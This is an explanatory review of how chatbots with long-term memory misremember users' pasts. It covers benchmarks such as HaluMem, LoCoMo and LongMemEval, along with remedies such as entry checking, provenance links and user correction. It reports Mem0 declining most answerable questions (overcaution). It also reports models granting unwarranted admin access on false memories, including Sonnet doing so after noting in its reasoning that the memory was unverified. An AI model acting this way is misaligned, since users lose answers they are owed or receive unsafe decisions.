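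The main objection to the conclusion is that HaluMem could not have traced errors to the retriever. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave retrieval out of their stage-by-stage tests because, they argue, it is mostly a matter of relevance and rarely involves a language model generating text. A retriever can't invent a sentence, but it can select the old bird count or only three of four purchases, and the reply is then false. HaluMem counts such a reply among the false or missing answers without recording that the right entry was in the store.

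Retrieval even affects HaluMem's score for updates. To decide whether an update had happened, GPT-4o looked at the ten entries most relevant to it. If the right entry existed but ranked eleventh, the system would have appeared to miss the update. *MemTrace* makes a similar criticism, that searching the store for a target memory may not reflect what the system did.

*MemTrace* has the opposite bias, which makes its evidence for retrieval errors more convincing. It attributes each error to the earliest decisive fault, so when the writer loses a fact, the error never counts against the retriever, even if the retriever would have missed the fact too. Retrieval still failed often in all three systems that had a retriever. This is partly because retrieval was limited to ten results, and with a higher limit, some of the errors would be attributed to other steps.

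These studies show that the mix of errors depends on the memory system's design, and that no single step is the main source in all systems. A system that searches transcripts can't have writing errors, and one that puts its whole store into the context window can't have retrieval errors. Before July 2026, Claude used one running summary for ordinary chats, so a false statement that came from that summary had to originate in the writing, the rewriting or the final reply. In a product that selects a few entries from hundreds, retrieval is at least as plausible a source of an error as writing.

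Errors in writing and updating memories probably cause a larger share of false statements than of wrong answers overall, because they can store a false claim, whereas a failed search often just leaves the chatbot without the fact. Nobody has measured this directly. HaluMem separates false answers from missing ones but doesn't trace either to a step. *MemTrace* traces failures to steps, but it groups false and missing answers together and has no clear category for invented facts. Adding that category and applying the method to only HaluMem's false answers would come close to settling the question.

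## Why a wrong memory is stated with confidence

The reply "You've applied to nursing school" reads the same whether the user said so clearly, said that they might apply, or never mentioned it. One explanation for this even tone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Memory systems store entries as plain assertions.
2. Answering models rely on the text in their context window.
3. The original conversation usually isn't there to compare with the entry.
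4. So the confidence of a reply follows the wording of the entry and not the evidence behind it.

Confidence here means how the reply is worded, for example whether it includes a "probably".

### How well the premises hold

The earlier results from Kwon and from Zhan and colleagues indicate that the first premise holds for most systems researchers have tested. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also tried four different language models as mem0's writer, and each removed the hedge from at least four of five remarks. Zep, a product that stores dated facts in a graph, was a partial exception. It never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 cases, but it turned 11 of 12 rumors into flat facts and dropped the attribution from all 12 claims that had one.

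To test the second premise, Kwon gave five models a false memory that a colleague, Alice, had administrator access, and asked them to decide whether to approve her requests. Kwon varied only the wording of the memory. The table shows how often each model gave Alice access she shouldn't have had.

| Wording of the false memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
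| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because of the mix of requests, some of which needed more access than even an administrator has. Hedging the claim made a large difference, but naming a source made little. When the false memory gave Alice too little access and was stated without hedging, the three models that Kwon tested refused all her legitimate requests, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

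These results concern decisions rather than chatbot replies, but Kwon found a similar pattern when models had to state a remembered answer without the work that supported it. They repeated a wrong answer in 50% to 100% of cases when the memory was written as plain fact, and never when it came with a warning not to trust it. Training probably explains part of this, since memory would be of little use to a chatbot that doubted every note about its user. But the experiments measured only the behavior, not its cause.

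The third premise doesn't hold for products that also search old chats, and a second source can help. When Kwon added a staff directory that contradicted the false memory, the three models tested made no wrong decisions. But the directory was always right, and the contradiction was explicit. Old conversations are often less clear. In the Grounding Layer study, models given the full conversations still acted on proposals that the user had ignored. *RENDER* (2026) compared answers based on ChatGPT-style memory with answers based on the raw conversation. Of nine models, three did significantly better with the memory, two significantly worse, and four showed no clear difference.

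GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini granted no access when the memory said "probably", "may" or "might". But these models were also responding to the wording, and they can't respond to a "may" that the memory's writer has dropped. Even when the hedge is kept, some models ignore it. Four of the five models in the table treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like a flat statement. Sonnet usually pointed out in its reasoning that nobody had verified the memory, then granted access anyway.

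Some products show the user where a memory came from, as ChatGPT now does. This may help the user check a claim, but the chatbot still states it just as confidently.

The argument also doesn't explain every confident error. Chatbots invent recollections even when their memory store is nearly empty or they have no store. In those cases, there is no entry whose wording they could be following.

### Questions with a false premise

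Researchers test for confident invention with questions that rest on a false assumption. Suppose a user who has never mentioned a dog asks, "What did I say about my dog?" Most retrievers return the closest entries even if none of them is relevant, so the context window might contain a note about the user's sister's cat. The answering model has to recognize that nothing there answers the question and reply "I have no record of a dog" rather than misremember a fact, such as "You said he was limping."

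LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), has included adversarial questions from the start. Maharana and colleagues gave pairs of language model agents personas and timelines of events, had them converse over many sessions, and had people edit the results. Adversarial questions are one of five types and make up 446 of the 1,986 questions in the current set. Maharana and colleagues reported that models with long context windows hallucinated significantly and had difficulty with these questions.

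Many later papers leave the adversarial questions out. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) omits them on the grounds that most of the methods it compares don't support them and that they mainly test whether a system can detect an unanswerable question. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) also scores only the other 1,540 questions. On a test with no unanswerable questions, abstaining never earns a point, so a system that always guesses has an advantage.

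LongMemEval, a test created by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), includes abstention, but it has little effect on the total score because only 30 of the 500 questions test it. Those 30 have a false premise, so the right answer is "I don't know". GPT-4o scored 60.6% overall when it read the full histories and 87.0% when it saw only the relevant sessions. Wu and colleagues don't report a separate abstention score. They also tested ChatGPT's memory by hand in August 2024. With GPT-4o, it got 57.7% of 97 questions right, but none of those questions tested abstention.

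Only 6% of the questions require abstention, so a system that never abstains could still score 94%. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.60%, which is 22 errors if the score covers all 500 questions. All 22 could be among the 30 abstention questions, so the score guarantees only that the system got at least eight of those right, although the true number is probably much higher.

A more specific estimate comes from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), which tested a simple search over raw conversations with GPT-4.1 mini as the answering model. It scored 89.20% on the full set and 90.14% without the abstention questions. Each answer was graded three times, so by subtraction the system passed 67 of 90 gradings on the abstention questions, or 74%:

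$$0.8920 \times 1{,}500 - 1{,}271 = 67.$$

With only 30 questions behind it, this figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 87%.

### Systems that decline too much

A system can score well on trap questions by refusing most questions. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 questions about what salespeople had told an assistant, 100 of them unanswerable. For the unanswerable questions, asking for clarification counted as declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers for all the systems.

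| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Share of refusals that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DISCERN | 91% | 2.9% | 93.8% |
| HippoRAG2 | 73% | 4.3% | 89.0% |
| Repeated searches of stored passages | 62% | 1.4% | 95.4% |
| Mem0 | 99% | 86.7% | 35.2% |

Mem0 would rank first if only the trap questions counted, but it also refused most of the questions it should have answered. The DISCERN team at Amazon designed both the test and the winning system, so the comparison between Mem0's results on the two kinds of question is more reliable than the ranking of systems.

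The same paper has some of the newest results on LoCoMo's adversarial questions. Most of the competing systems wrongly refused 34% to 68% of the answerable questions, and only 29% to 45% of their refusals were right. A system that refused every question would have been right 22% of the time.

Real users probably ask few questions with a false premise, so unnecessary refusals matter more. If 20 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, DISCERN's rates would give about 18 correct refusals and 28 wrong ones.

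A single abstention rate for a memory product can be misleading, because abstention also depends on more than the product. In *RealCompanion* (2026), which uses real long-term conversations, mem0 declined to answer only 4.4% of the answerable questions it reached, all about one person. Another product, Supermemory, declined 100% of the unanswerable questions about one person and 63.2% of those about another.

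Declining to answer is also easier than correcting the user. The June 2026 benchmark *MemTrace*, which shares its name with the error-tracing method described earlier, measures the two separately. When a fact was absent from the history, Mem0, A-Mem and REMem abstained 99.3%, 97.4% and 94.0% of the time. But when a question's premise contradicted something in their memory, they rarely corrected it. If the user who gave up on nursing school in June later asks, "When does my nursing course start?", the chatbot should mention the June decision, because saying only that it doesn't know the date is honest but leaves the mistake uncorrected.

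*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a successor to *LongMemEval* that tests agents' memory of the environments they work in, requires the model to explain why a premise is wrong. Its accuracy score counts a bare "unknown" as an error.

### Whether confidence predicts accuracy

A chatbot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it makes 100 statements about a user's past:

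| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The chatbot is calibrated in the second row but overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the number of statements:

$$0.8 \times |0.95 - 0.85| + 0.2 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.08.$$

To be useful, a chatbot's stated confidence has to be lower for false statements than for true ones, as well as calibrated. If 80 of its 100 statements are right and it attaches "80% sure" to all of them, its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which ones to doubt.

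Nobody appears to have published this kind of table for a chatbot's recollections of its users. *Agent Zero Memory* reports a confidence with each answer, but leaves it to future work to ensure that answers given a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Some papers use "calibrated" more loosely. Ahuja and colleagues call DISCERN the best-calibrated system because it declines the right questions, which is different from stating a confidence that matches its accuracy.

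The closest evidence comes from *Ground Truth First* (2026), which tested memory systems on simulated users with histories of up to nine weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 972 answers with each system. The most accurate system produced 132 errors, of which 124 (93.9%) were specific false answers. The least accurate, a similarity search over stored records, produced 263 errors, with 165 (62.7%) specific false answers and 98 abstentions.

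The better memory removed nearly all the unnecessary abstentions but only a quarter of the false answers. However, a second grading model put false answers at 23% to 24% of the total for all four memory systems tested. Users of the better system get fewer wrong answers, but almost none of the remaining ones express any doubt.

### Storing the doubt with the entry

If a model's confidence follows the wording of a memory entry, one remedy is to keep the speaker's doubt in the entry. Kwon instructed the memory writer to preserve hedges, attributions and signs of how recent a claim was. Wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the model referred 70% of cases to a person, up from 35%. Statements the speaker had made confidently stayed confident, and the model acted on them correctly. The sample was small, and the memory writer still dropped some hedges.

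Adding a warning to a memory stated as fact was less reliable. In another access test, a note that nobody had verified the memory cut wrong decisions from 77% to 18% with Sonnet but had no effect with GPT-4o mini or Qwen. *Ground Truth First* found that claims marked "unconfirmed" still appeared as facts in later answers. Kwon argues that a model can ignore a label beside a confident sentence more easily than a doubt within the sentence. That may be right, but "recorded but never verified" worked on GPT-4o mini and Qwen in the first table, so small differences in wording or set-up could matter just as much.

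Warnings also do harm when the memory is correct. Kwon's note made models hand off as many as 74% of the decisions they should have made themselves, and an instruction not to trust the memory made them hand off all of them. Zhan and colleagues got better results from labels that came with a rule about what each label permits.

Preserving doubt can't fix every kind of entry. A memory writer can keep the user's "may", but when it wrongly infers that a new job caused a move to Boston, the conversation contains no hedge to keep, so the writer would have to mark its own inference as uncertain. Entries can also go stale. In Kwon's test of natural staleness, Alice had been an administrator but lost that access outside the recorded conversation. The stored memory had no hedge, and Sonnet granted 69% to 75% of the requests based on it. A hedge from the original conversation wouldn't have shown that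 the fact had expired, although a date might have prompted some caution.

### Whether users notice

Nobody appears to have measured how often users notice when a chatbot with memory misstates their past, or how often they come to believe the error. Grush recognized the fake stock as part of a simulation, but users don't report errors they accept as true, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often people are fooled. A proper study would put false entries in the memory stores of consenting users and count how many they noticed.

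Some false memories would be nearly impossible to catch, because the chatbot never states them. In the Hindustan Times reprint, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compares memory to a social media feed that a few posts can quietly reshape. In the article's example, someone mentions being stressed about money, and weeks later the chatbot steers them toward higher-paying jobs. If the system had misread the original remark, the user would see only the resulting career advice, which might seem slightly odd.

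In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that a chatbot's error can do more than give someone a false belief. She starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking and remembering can extend across a person and the things they use. The classic example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory. Osler imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. When he asks for his favorite places in New York, it lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. Because Otto remembers by means of the chatbot, Osler says, the error becomes part of his remembering. A generated photo of him at the museum might even give him a vivid false memory of a visit.

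People often rely on others to confirm what happened, and a couple who share a false memory can make each other surer of it. Osler argues that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, is both a record and a conversation partner. Its written answers look authoritative and its friendly agreement feels like confirmation from someone else, so a mistaken personal story can come to feel more real, even to a user who doesn't think the chatbot is a person.

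Osler supports this with thought experiments and reported cases, not measurements. The main case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a Replika chatbot had affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin. Chail had psychosis, and the false belief was his own, so the case doesn't show that a memory error can start a delusion. Osler also calls it speculative to say that the chatbot helped turn his belief into action.

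Osler notes that a reader can accept the point about confirmation while doubting that Otto's mind extends into a chatbot. Whether that point applies to ordinary users is an empirical question. Shared remembering can also correct mistakes. For example, a chatbot with an accurate record could remind a user that they described an argument differently in March.

The false-premise tests measure whether a chatbot accepts a claim about the past that its record doesn't support. In OP-Bench, GPT-4o mini became much worse at resisting false memories once it had a memory system. If a user says, "You remember how my sister never supported me", and the chatbot agrees without any record of it, it provides the confirmation that worries Osler. The risk is probably greatest for claims about feelings and relationships, because a user can't check whether they were unhappy last spring the way Otto can check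 the museum's location by going there.

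## Whether checking, sourcing and user correction work

Developers have tried four remedies for misremembered facts: checking an entry before storing it, linking it to the messages it came from, keeping the raw conversation instead of a summary, and letting users correct what the chatbot remembers. Each removes some errors but depends on an assumption that is only partly true.

### Checking an entry before storing it

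Checking relies on a model or rule that can judge an entry better than whatever wrote it. The three language models that Liu and Zhao tested as checkers let through most of the unsupported entries.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, try to get a steadier judgment by asking the same model several times. The model reads a proposed entry together with its context and rates how strongly the context supports it, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The software collects $K$ ratings $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and stores the entry only if

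$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \geq \tau.$$

The recommended settings are $K = 5$ and $\tau = 0.7$. If "The user has applied to nursing school" received ratings of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the average would be 0.56, which is below $\tau$, so the system would discard the entry.

To test this, Zhang and Li took facts from LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat and had a model change one detail in each, such as the country someone had moved from. They ran the check on both versions, so half of the candidates were false. The counts in this table are calculated from their published rates.

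| Conversations and checking model | True entries stored | False entries stored | False share of stored entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-32B | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| LoCoMo, Llama-3.3-70B | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 19.0% |
| Multi-Session Chat, Qwen2.5-32B | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |
| Multi-Session Chat, Llama-3.3-70B | 38 of 41 | 18 of 41 | 32.1% |

With the same model and threshold, the check was too strict on the LoCoMo conversations, where Qwen discarded 42% of the true entries, and too lax on Multi-Session Chat, where it kept nearly all the true entries but also stored more than half of the false ones. Zhang and Li say this is because people in Multi-Session Chat state facts about themselves outright, while facts in LoCoMo are often implicit or spread over many messages. On short, artificial texts, Qwen kept every true entry and only 1.2% of what it stored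 was false, but Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper limit.

When fewer candidates are false, the check discards more good entries for each bad one it removes. Suppose a writer produces 100 entries, of which 20 are unsupported, as in Liu and Zhao's sample. At Qwen's LoCoMo rates, the check would remove 14 bad entries and 34 good ones, and 11% of the remaining store would be false. At its Multi-Session Chat rates, it would remove about nine bad entries and six good ones, leaving 13% false. Which result is better depends on what the entries contain, since losing a record of a user's nut allergy is worse than keeping a false record that they have two dogs.

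The experiment was also easier than real memory writing because Zhang and Li had put the true version of each fact into memory beforehand, so every false candidate contradicted something the system already had. Most unsupported entries contradict nothing already stored. A check that relies on such contradictions could also block real changes. If the store contains "The user works at a garden center" and the user changes jobs, the new entry "The user works at a bakery" looks much like one of the false candidates. The benchmarks don't measure how often this happens.

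Asking the model five times doesn't help much. On the artificial texts, averaging ten ratings instead of using one improved precision by at most two points. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a model that consistently reads "may apply" as "has applied".

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, do without a language model in the check. Each proposed value has to cite a passage, and the software accepts the value only if:

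- the proposal is complete, with a source and a date;
- the cited passage really appears in that source;
- every content word of the value appears in the passage, in the same order.

This rule accepted all 60 supported values in the test and rejected all 179 false ones. A Qwen model given the same job accepted 72 of the false values and rejected 3 of the supported ones.

The perfect score depends largely on how Cui and colleagues made the false values. They inserted a negation, substituted a word from outside the passage or changed the word order, all of which break the rule, but leaving words out does not. The rule would accept "apply to nursing school" from "I may apply to nursing school if my sister's asthma settles", and "work at the garden center" from "I don't work at the garden center anymore". It also doesn't check whom a value describes, so "asthma" could pass as the user's own condition.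 Yet it would reject an accurate paraphrase such as "considering a nursing degree". Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't establish whether a value is true or who did what. It is probably more useful for dates, doses and prices than for plans.

Some false entries will get past any check, so a system can also limit what it does with new entries. *MemTX* (2026), a separate project despite the similar name, distinguishes writing an entry from committing to it. Entries go through stages, and the system bases irreversible actions only on mature ones.

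### Keeping the source with the entry

Recording where a memory came from helps only if a person or program checks the memory against that source. They could do this when the system saves the memory, when it replies, or when a user complains.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, make the source part of the entry. Their system, MemIR, works in five steps:

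1. It groups the conversation into pages and cuts them into spans, which are verbatim pieces of text.
2. A language model marks search cues in the spans: handles (references to people and things), times, and pivots (topics).
3. A language model writes claims. Each claim must link to at least one span, and only claims count as facts.
4. When a question arrives, the system searches all these pieces and follows each result to the claims linked to it. It drops results that lead to no claim.
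5. A language model picks the most useful claims, up to six on LoCoMo. The answering model receives them with their spans and times, and with an instruction to report insufficient evidence if they don't answer the question.

In the nursing-school example, a careless writer might store the flat entry "The user plans to go to nursing school and take evening classes." In typed form, the same conversation could look like this:

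| Type | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Page | The conversation of 3 March |
| Span 1 (user) | "I may apply to nursing school if my sister's asthma settles." |
| Span 2 (assistant) | "You could look at evening classes." |
| Span 3 (user) | "Do you have a good soup recipe?" |
| Handle | "my sister": the user's sister |
| Time | 3 March |
| Pivot | Going back to school |
| Claim A, from span 1 | The user may apply to nursing school if their sister's asthma settles. |
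| Claim B, from spans 2 and 3 | The assistant suggested evening classes, and the user changed the subject. |

The typed version keeps the two speakers separate, and claim B needs span 3 because only that span shows that the user ignored the suggestion. But the rule in step 3 requires only that a link exists. A claim that the user has applied to nursing school could satisfy the rule by linking to span 1, and the answering model would then have to detect that the claim doesn't match the span.

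Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, adds a check of the link itself. Eywa first stores each user message unchanged. Ordinary software marks names, dates, amounts, quotations and similar details in it, and a language model then proposes facts. To enter the store, a fact has to pass four tests:

- Its wording overlaps enough with the source.
- Exact values such as dates and prices match.
- Its subject appears in the source or among the people and things already known.
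- It preserves any negation or uncertainty.

The last test is meant to catch the missing "may". In an audit, the four tests together rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, but Joshi doesn't report how many of the other 121 were right. The test of exact values is the most reliable, but it seldom applies. Only 59 of the 2,541 facts that Eywa stored in its main LoCoMo run contained such a value.

The published gains are clearer for MemIR, which Jin and colleagues compared with a dozen or so other systems. These are scores from a grading model, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the answers:

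| Test | MemIR | Best other system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo, one fact needed | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo, several facts needed | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| LoCoMo, questions about time | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo, open-domain questions | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM-100K, average | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| BEAM-100K, contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| BEAM-100K, abstention | 37.5 | 25.0 |

BEAM-100K has 400 questions about 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each. On LoCoMo, MemIR scored about 83%, weighted by the number of questions, compared with 82% for SimpleMem, its strongest rival there. MemIR's gains on contradictions and abstention are more relevant to misremembering, but its abstention score was 37.5, so it usually failed to decline to answer when it should have.

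Eywa scored 90.2% on LoCoMo, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as writer and answering model, and 81.5% on a test also called BEAM. Joshi presents this BEAM as new, although it has the same ten categories as the one Jin and colleagues used. It has 700 questions and was run with stronger models, so the two BEAM results aren't comparable. Both LoCoMo results leave out the adversarial questions, the ones that test for invented memories.

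None of these scores isolates the effect of provenance. Joshi didn't test Eywa without its validation step. Jin and colleagues removed parts of MemIR one at a time, but no version differed only in whether the answering model saw the sources. The quality of the model that writes the memories also matters. The small model Qwen3 32B answered 69.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly from memories it had written itself, and 79.7% from memories Sonnet had written.

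A system may also store a source without giving it to the answering model. MemIR sends the spans to the answering model along with the claims, but Eywa normally sends only compact facts. For some kinds of question, such as requests for a list or a count, Eywa can add up to six short excerpts from the original conversation. It can assemble fuller evidence for audits, but that process is separate from the one that normally produces replies. The chatbot could therefore repeat a false claim even if Eywa has a working link from that claim to the message that disproves it. Providing the source does not guarantee a correct answer either, since the models in the Grounding Layer study made errors even when given the whole conversation.

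Better sourcing also doesn't help when the retriever misses an entry. Of Eywa's 59 failures on LongMemEval-S, 27 involved facts that it never retrieved and another 12 involved facts that it retrieved but dropped before the reply. It did worst on questions about what the assistant had said, answering 73.2% correctly, but it correctly answered all 70 questions about the user's own statements in a single session.

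### Raw conversation or written entries

Storing only the raw conversation eliminates errors made in writing memory entries. This approach still depends on the system finding the right passages later and the answering model interpreting them correctly.

An's controlled comparison, in which verbatim passages scored 16 to 22 points higher than extracted entries, is still the best evidence for this approach. The published LoCoMo scores that Joshi lists point the same way. True Memory Pro, which searches verbatim events, scored 93.0%, compared with 75.8% for MemOS and 64.6% for Mem0. These scores come from different models, prompts and graders, and Joshi warns against reading them as a ranking.

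Written entries do better in tests on facts that change. Cui and colleagues used FactConsolidation, a test with conflicting statements in which the latest one counts as right. For example, it first lists the film director Cédric Klapisch as a citizen of France and later as a citizen of Malaysia, so the right answer is Malaysia. Every system gave the answering model a similar amount of text, about 500 tokens per question for GPT-5.4. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, out of 100.

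| What the system searched | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text, by keyword | 29.3 | 22.9 |
| Raw text, by embedding | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Mem0 | 33.1 | 23.3 |
| Zep | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| A-Mem | 42.4 | 36.7 |
| MemTxn | 49.3 | 42.9 |

MemTxn's lead isn't surprising, because it shows the answering model only the latest of several conflicting values, and the test counts the latest value as correct. A-Mem's lead over raw search is more informative. Raw search returns the old and new statements together, so the model has to pick one, and for Klapisch it answered France. The test uses made-up facts about the world, though. In conversation the latest statement isn't always the right one, for example when a user plays Dana the nurse in June without having changed jobs.

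Putting the whole history in the context window also avoids the search, but it makes the model process far more text and hasn't worked better. On LongMemEval-S, Eywa scored 88.2% with GPT-4o on a budget of 3,200 tokens, while GPT-4o scored 60.6% when it read the full histories, which were about 36 times as long. The scoring methods differ, and newer models handle long inputs better. Most of Eywa's gain probably comes from selecting text rather than summarizing it, because the simple search over raw conversations in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* did about as well.

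A supporter of raw storage can argue that a system writing a memory entry can't know what the user will ask later. It may leave out a detail that seems trivial but turns out to be the answer, and no later step can restore it. A verbatim passage also adds nothing to what was said in the conversation. If the answering model misinterprets the passage, the evidence is still there for a better model to read correctly.

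The best reply is that raw storage only postpones the interpretation. A model still has to work out that the garden center job ended, that "Perfect, make that the default" referred to invitations, and that Dana's career isn't the user's. It has to do this again for every question, usually from a few fragments and with little time. A model that writes memory entries can do it once and mark the old job as over. Users can also read through a hundred entries, but not two years of chats.

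These arguments support keeping both the entries and the conversation, with the entries as an index. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a system that answers from compact entries, checks the source when necessary, and writes back only what it confirmed there, so its new entries address questions that someone actually asked. Combining entries with passages doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. An found no detectable gain on LoCoMo from adding entries to passages. The advantages are more likely to be lower cost and easier updating.

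### What users can see, correct and delete

ChatGPT and Claude both let users inspect and change the chatbot's memory, but they differ in how much they show. The table describes the current versions, according to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user sees | A summary of the main points, and a list of sources under some replies | Every remembered topic, and links to old chats that a search has used |
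| How to correct an error | Type a correction into the summary, edit a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic, or tell Claude |
| How to delete a memory | Delete it from the summary or the saved memories | Delete the topic, or reset all memory |
| After the user deletes a chat | Saved memories from it may remain | Memory entries from it remain |

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was adding a list of sources to ChatGPT to show some of the context behind a personalized answer. Users can open a source, such as an old chat, or mark it as not relevant. In Claude, users change a topic by describing the correction in a prompt bar, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. If a language model then makes the change, the user should reread the result, because another rewrite could introduce new errors.

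Users can turn off the setting that lets Gemini pick up details from past chats. Unlike correcting one detail, this gives up the accurate memories along with the false ones.

### Whether user control is enough

A company could argue that these controls make perfect accuracy unnecessary, because nobody knows a user's life better than the user. The argument has three premises:

1. Users can see the entry behind a false statement.
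2. They notice that it is wrong.
3. Their correction reaches every copy.
4. So users can fix misremembered facts themselves.

The premise that users can see what the chatbot has stored is close to true for Claude, since Anthropic promises that users can view everything it remembers, organized by topic. It is weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI says that the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that the list of sources may not show every factor behind a reply. A user who gets odd career advice may therefore find no explanation in either place. They can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer is also generated and could contain errors.

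The weakest assumption behind user correction is that users will notice errors. They are most likely to notice when the chatbot openly states a plain fact. Someone without pets will notice a remark about their two dogs, and will probably correct it at once. But users may not know that an entry exists, since ChatGPT wrote about 96% of its saved memories without a detectable request. Some false entries also look right, such as the one that gives the sister's asthma as the user's reason for wanting to be a nurse.

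ChatGPT's history is evidence against relying on users to correct a chatbot's memory. OpenAI let users view and delete individual memories from the start, and from September 2024 a "Memory updated" notice gave them quick access to the list. Saved memories still went stale so often that OpenAI gave this as a reason for replacing the system. This suggests that many users don't check the list even when it is a few clicks away, though it doesn't show that they miss errors when they do check.

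Correcting a false memory may not correct every copy of it. Anthropic says that a change to one topic in Claude's memory applies to every conversation from then on, which is strong evidence that corrections work for Claude's memory entries. But the old chat still exists, and Claude can find it in a search. Claude can also import memories from other assistants, a feature that Anthropic calls experimental. If a user imports a false memory from ChatGPT and later corrects it there, the copy in Claude presumably stays wrong.

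OpenAI tells users who want to remove information from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information. It also tells them to remove the information from anywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off and on again does not replace these steps, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

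These instructions make sense for private information that a user regrets sharing, but they work poorly for a misremembered fact. Suppose ChatGPT has wrongly stored that the user plans to take evening classes. The conversation of 3 March correctly shows that the assistant suggested the classes and the user ignored the suggestion. If the user deletes only the memory entry, the background process that revises ChatGPT's memory could later reread that conversation and repeat the mistake. If they delete the conversation too, they lose an accurate record of their plans for nursing school. Typing a correction seems better than deleting anything, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether a correction overrides a conflicting old chat.

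Even if each premise is mostly true, the conclusion can fail, because all three have to hold for the same entry:

$$P(\text{fixed}) = P(\text{visible}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{visible}) \times P(\text{corrected everywhere} \mid \text{noticed}).$$

If each of the three probabilities were 80%, users would fix only about half of the false entries ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The 80% is a made-up figure, and it is probably too high for the chance that a user notices a false entry.

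Timing is another problem with the argument. A user who finds the false entry about evening classes after an assistant has paid a course deposit can correct the memory but may not get the money back. The best time to ask the user to check an entry is when the chatbot saves it, while they still remember what they said. Claude does something like this for sensitive topics such as health, which it doesn't save by default. If a user allows it to save them, a notice appears each time so they can review what it saved. Doing the same for every entry would be tiresome, but a notice that showed the user's sentence beside the new entry would make a missing "may" much easier to spot.
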